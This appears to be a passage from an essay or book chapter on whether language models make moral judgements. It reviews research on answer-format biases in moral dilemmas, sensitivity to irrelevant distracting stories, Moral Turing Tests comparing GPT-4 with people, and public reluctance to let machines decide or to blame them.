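
A consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Anthropic found patterns for emotions, scored −0.91 when it answered without extended reasoning and the prompt listed "yes" before "no". A model would get that score if it answered "no" to nearly everything, for example by approving 4% of the time and denying that it was opposed 95% of the time. Huang attributes 0.70 of the bias to the word "no" and 0.21 to its being listed second, so listing it first would reduce the bias to 0.49 (0.70 − 0.21), which is still large.

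Some newer models looked much better on this measure but had a different problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, scored only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the model tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing (0.42 on the same scale). A bias towards the word "no" had presumably cancelled this out in the ordinary format. The format affected every model's answers in at least one setting, though all the effects were small for Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning.

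Huang found evidence that these models have moral views, rather than only reacting to words. The models rated how acceptable each option was, and their ratings were fairly stable across a variety of scales and wordings. When they stated a decision in their own words, another model could classify it reliably, with two classifiers from different companies agreeing on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. The decisions also matched the ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So a model can have a stable position on a dilemma that a yes-or-no question fails to measure.

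Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. This weakens some older claims about which moral views models hold, and Oh and Demberg argued that previous conclusions were no longer valid.

Stability is only half of what the care robot's tester was looking for. Huang's experiment changed the questions but kept the stories the same. It therefore shows that some models keep their positions when the questions are reworded, if the format allows it, but not which facts in the stories those positions depend on.

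### A bad smell in the prompt

Experimenters have tried to make people's moral judgements harsher by exposing them to fart sprays and filthy desks. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tried something similar on language models by putting a short story before each moral question. The stories were pleasant (a picnic, for example), neutral, or unpleasant (a foul smell, for example). They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might give someone a real excuse for neglecting a duty.

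Many of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver or ignore him. Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to give the right answer. The largest average drop, over 30%, was in a very small version of Llama. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that model's score, so much of the drop may have come from the extra text. Neutral stories are a fairer baseline, and compared with them the largest average drop was a little over 10%.

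Unpleasant stories tended to make the models more critical of other people's behaviour. However, the verdicts on other people from GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four main models, did not change significantly.

The similarity that Shaw and colleagues see between their findings and human psychology is doubtful. Landy and Goodwin found that incidental disgust has at most a very small effect on people's moral verdicts. Some of the small models changed their verdicts much more than that, although they have no bodies. They may have learned that writers who describe disgusting things often go on to condemn somebody, or the unpleasant story may have activated an internal state that carried over into the next answer. Neither would be a good reason to call an act wrong. Anyone who thinks machines are free of the irrelevant influences that distort human judgement should find this worrying, at least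 about small models.

### The Moral Turing Test

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice see only one answer, so whether they find it convincing is a separate question from whether the model is consistent. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a computer's intelligence by seeing whether judges could distinguish its answers from a person's. Colin Allen and two colleagues adapted this test to morality in 2000. They realized a machine might fail because its answers were noticeably better than a person's, so they also proposed a version in which judges say whose answers are more moral.

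In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the test with GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five broke a moral rule, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, the researchers chose the best student answer and paired it with GPT-4's first answer.

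Researchers showed the ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults without mentioning a computer, and only seven later guessed that one was involved. The participants compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities. Scoring a preference for GPT-4 as 1, a preference for the student as −1 and no preference as 0 gives totals from −10 to 10 over the ten pairs. For example, a participant who preferred GPT-4 five times and the student three times, with two ties, would have a total of 2. GPT-4's average total was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 2.1 for agreement with the answer, 1.5 for trustworthiness and 1.2 for virtue. Participants rated the two sources as equally compassionate.

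The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant did so correctly for seven of the ten pairs. GPT-4 therefore passed the test of quality, but people could often tell its answers from a person's. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers by their quality. Participants could also have used length and wording as clues, since GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer on average and most participants said that length and word choice differed.

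Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4 with psychopaths, who can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. In support, they note that GPT-4 stood out in people's ratings for intelligence and rationality but not for emotion or compassion. This part of their argument is weak, because people rated GPT-4 just as compassionate as the students, and nobody would take those ratings as evidence that the students were psychopaths.

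In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger rival than first-year students, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column The Ethicist in *The New York Times*. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on readers' dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Maximilian Maier, who worked with Cheung, told PsyPost that people should not rely uncritically on such advice, because it can seem compelling on the surface.

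People judge the same advice differently if they think a machine wrote it. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 dilemmas from thirty people and two early GPT-3.5 models. About 150 other people read some of these answers, guessed who had written each one (with a small bonus for each correct guess), and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one.

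In dilemmas like the footbridge case, people agreed more with the newer model's answers than with other people's. But overall they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not it had. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. Their experiment can't establish what caused it, because they recorded people's beliefs about the source but didn't control those beliefs. Someone who dislikes an answer based on counting lives might therefore decide that a computer wrote it. The researchers suggest that people may expect machines to reason this way, although the models they tested were no more utilitarian than the human participants.

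### What a high rating measures

Aharoni's participants had only the text of GPT-4's ten answers to go on, so they would have given the same ratings for virtue and trustworthiness if the answers had been printed on cards, though nobody thinks that a card has judged anything. The ratings are evidence that the text is good, but many different processes could have produced it, including copying.

One of the students might also have copied her answer from a website, but we could talk to her afterwards, change the example, and see whether she could explain the difference. Tests like Huang's begin to do this for a model. They are better evidence of judgement than any rating, because people can rate an answer written on a card even though the card cannot respond to a new version of the question.

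A single rating also hides the kind of failure that Cheung and colleagues found. A woman might get four thoughtful paragraphs from a model advising her not to move her father into a care home, and her brother might then get equally thoughtful advice not to keep their father at home. Each could rate the advice highly, and neither would discover the contradiction unless they compared answers.

Even perfect consistency would not show that the model had judged anything to be wrong. According to a sentimentalist such as Hume, that would require feeling disapproval, which neither the ratings nor the consistency tests measure. Someone who thinks a moral judgement is a kind of belief can learn more from these experiments, because a system that applies a distinction correctly in new cases and ignores irrelevant differences is doing part of what a person with a moral belief does.

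### Who people want to decide

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the minds of characters including a baby, a dog, God and the robot Kismet. Their answers varied mainly along two dimensions. *Experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and joy, and *agency* is the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. People generally attribute some agency to machines but almost no experience.

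This could make people reluctant to let machines decide moral questions. Bigman and Gray tested this in a series of online experiments, published in 2018 as *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Most of the experiments had a few hundred participants from the United States and Canada. In the five shown in the table below, some participants read about a person making a decision and others read about a computer making it. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide.

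| Decision | Rating for a person | Rating for a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, after which the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human decider even when the computer made the same choice and the child recovered, so they weren't merely afraid that a computer would choose badly.

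Bigman and Gray also asked participants how well each decider could think and feel, to find out how much of the gap depends on perceived lack of feeling. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the gap into a part associated with each rating and a remainder. In the parole experiment, their estimates imply that perceived thinking accounts for about 49% of the gap and perceived feeling for 11%. In a version of the drone experiment that didn't mention compassion, the figures are about 38% and 48%. When the surgery succeeded, perceived thinking had a significant effect but perceived feeling did not. People therefore seem to object to machines partly because they see them as less able to feel, but in some cases machines' perceived lack of thinking ability matters more.

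Mediation analysis can't establish causes by itself. For example, someone who hates the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it low on everything. In two further experiments, Bigman and Gray varied how much feeling they attributed to the decider. In one, an army officer, Colonel Jones, had to decide on a drone strike. His acceptability rating was 2.76 when they described him as having little capacity for feeling and 3.24 when they described him as able to feel a great deal. This is better evidence that people think feeling matters, and because the colonel is human in both versions, a general dislike of computers can't explain the difference.

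In the other experiment, 240 people listened to a medical computer that either spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, or spoke in a flat voice and said it had none. The two groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found it for the computer to decide about the surgery. Bigman and Gray suspect that any benefit of seeming emotional was offset because people find such a machine unnerving.

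Other changes had more effect. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone, and only 4 chose the computer alone. In another experiment, people chose between a doctor and a computer. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% picked the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% picked the computer. But this depended on seeing the two figures side by side. Participants who read about only one decider still rated the expert computer slightly below the average doctor, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

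These experiments all concerned decisions about life, death or prison, and took place before chatbots became popular. Bigman and Gray also didn't check whether people object just as much to computers making non-moral decisions. Aharoni's more recent study found the same contrast within a single group. The participants who had preferred GPT-4's answers were then rather unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice, rating their willingness at 2.4 out of 5 on average. Attitudes may be changing, though, since Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of people would now delegate some moral decisions to AI.

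### Whether appearing moral is enough

Coeckelbergh argued that human morality relies on appearances, and that robots that appeared fully moral might therefore be acceptable. The blind ratings partly support him, because people who didn't know the source found a machine's words at least as virtuous as a person's. But people are much less willing to let a machine decide once they know that it is involved.

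Coeckelbergh could reply that looking like a machine is part of how something appears, and that GPT-4 seems moral on a page but not in an operating theatre. That would save the claim that people go by appearances. But the words on the page stay the same when people learn who wrote them. If people then respond differently, it is because their beliefs about what produced the words have changed, and Coeckelbergh had hoped we could do without such beliefs.

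The expressive computer voice seems to test Coeckelbergh's view more directly, but participants did not find it very convincing. They rated the expressive computer's capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out of 5, compared with 1.14 for the flat one. Coeckelbergh imagined a robot that seemed fully moral and emotional, and no participant met one. The result shows that a warm voice and a claim to have emotions are not enough, but a much more convincing machine might have persuaded more people.

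People can also rate a machine's advice highly and refuse to let it decide. Adam, in Sparrow's story, could admire the app's advice about his father and still think the decision was his to make. Someone might refuse to delegate for this reason even if she were sure the machine had feelings. But 72% picked the more successful computer, which suggests that many people will give up their reluctance if enough lives are at stake.

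None of this shows whether people are right. They may be prejudiced against machines that would make better decisions, or sensibly cautious about text that reads well. Surveys can measure what people will accept, which matters to a hospital that wants its patients' trust, but a majority could be mistaken about what moral judgement requires.

### Blame when a machine seems to have a mind

People often blame machines. Aharoni's participants thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever become conscious, but they also thought AI systems should bear some responsibility for the information they share (3.5 out of 5 on average). They may have meant only that somebody should correct the system, or they may think, like Semler, that a being without experience could be responsible for what it did.

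People seem to blame a machine more when they see more of a mind in it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about a hundred people in which one group received information that led them to attribute more thought and feeling to an AI. This group held the AI more responsible for a wrong and the company behind it less responsible. Both effects were small, and the evidence for them is fragile. They were only just significant on one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in one direction and are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests.

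*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* examined how people explained failure in a game they had played with a human, a robot or a computer. The more capable of feeling they thought the robot was, the more responsible they held it for the failure. There was no such relationship for the computer. Perhaps a body or a face makes blaming a machine feel more natural, but a correlation can't show that seeing feelings in the robot caused the blame. People who were already angry with the robot might have begun to see feelings in it.

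If the effect on companies is real, robots that appear emotional could divert blame from the people responsible for them. If a care robot injured a patient and then apologised in a trembling voice, the patient's family might direct some of their anger at the robot and think less about the manager who had ignored three reports of a faulty arm. Véliz warned of something like this. A manufacturer that could reduce its share of the blame by making its robots look sorry would have a financial reason to do so, whether or not the robots felt anything.
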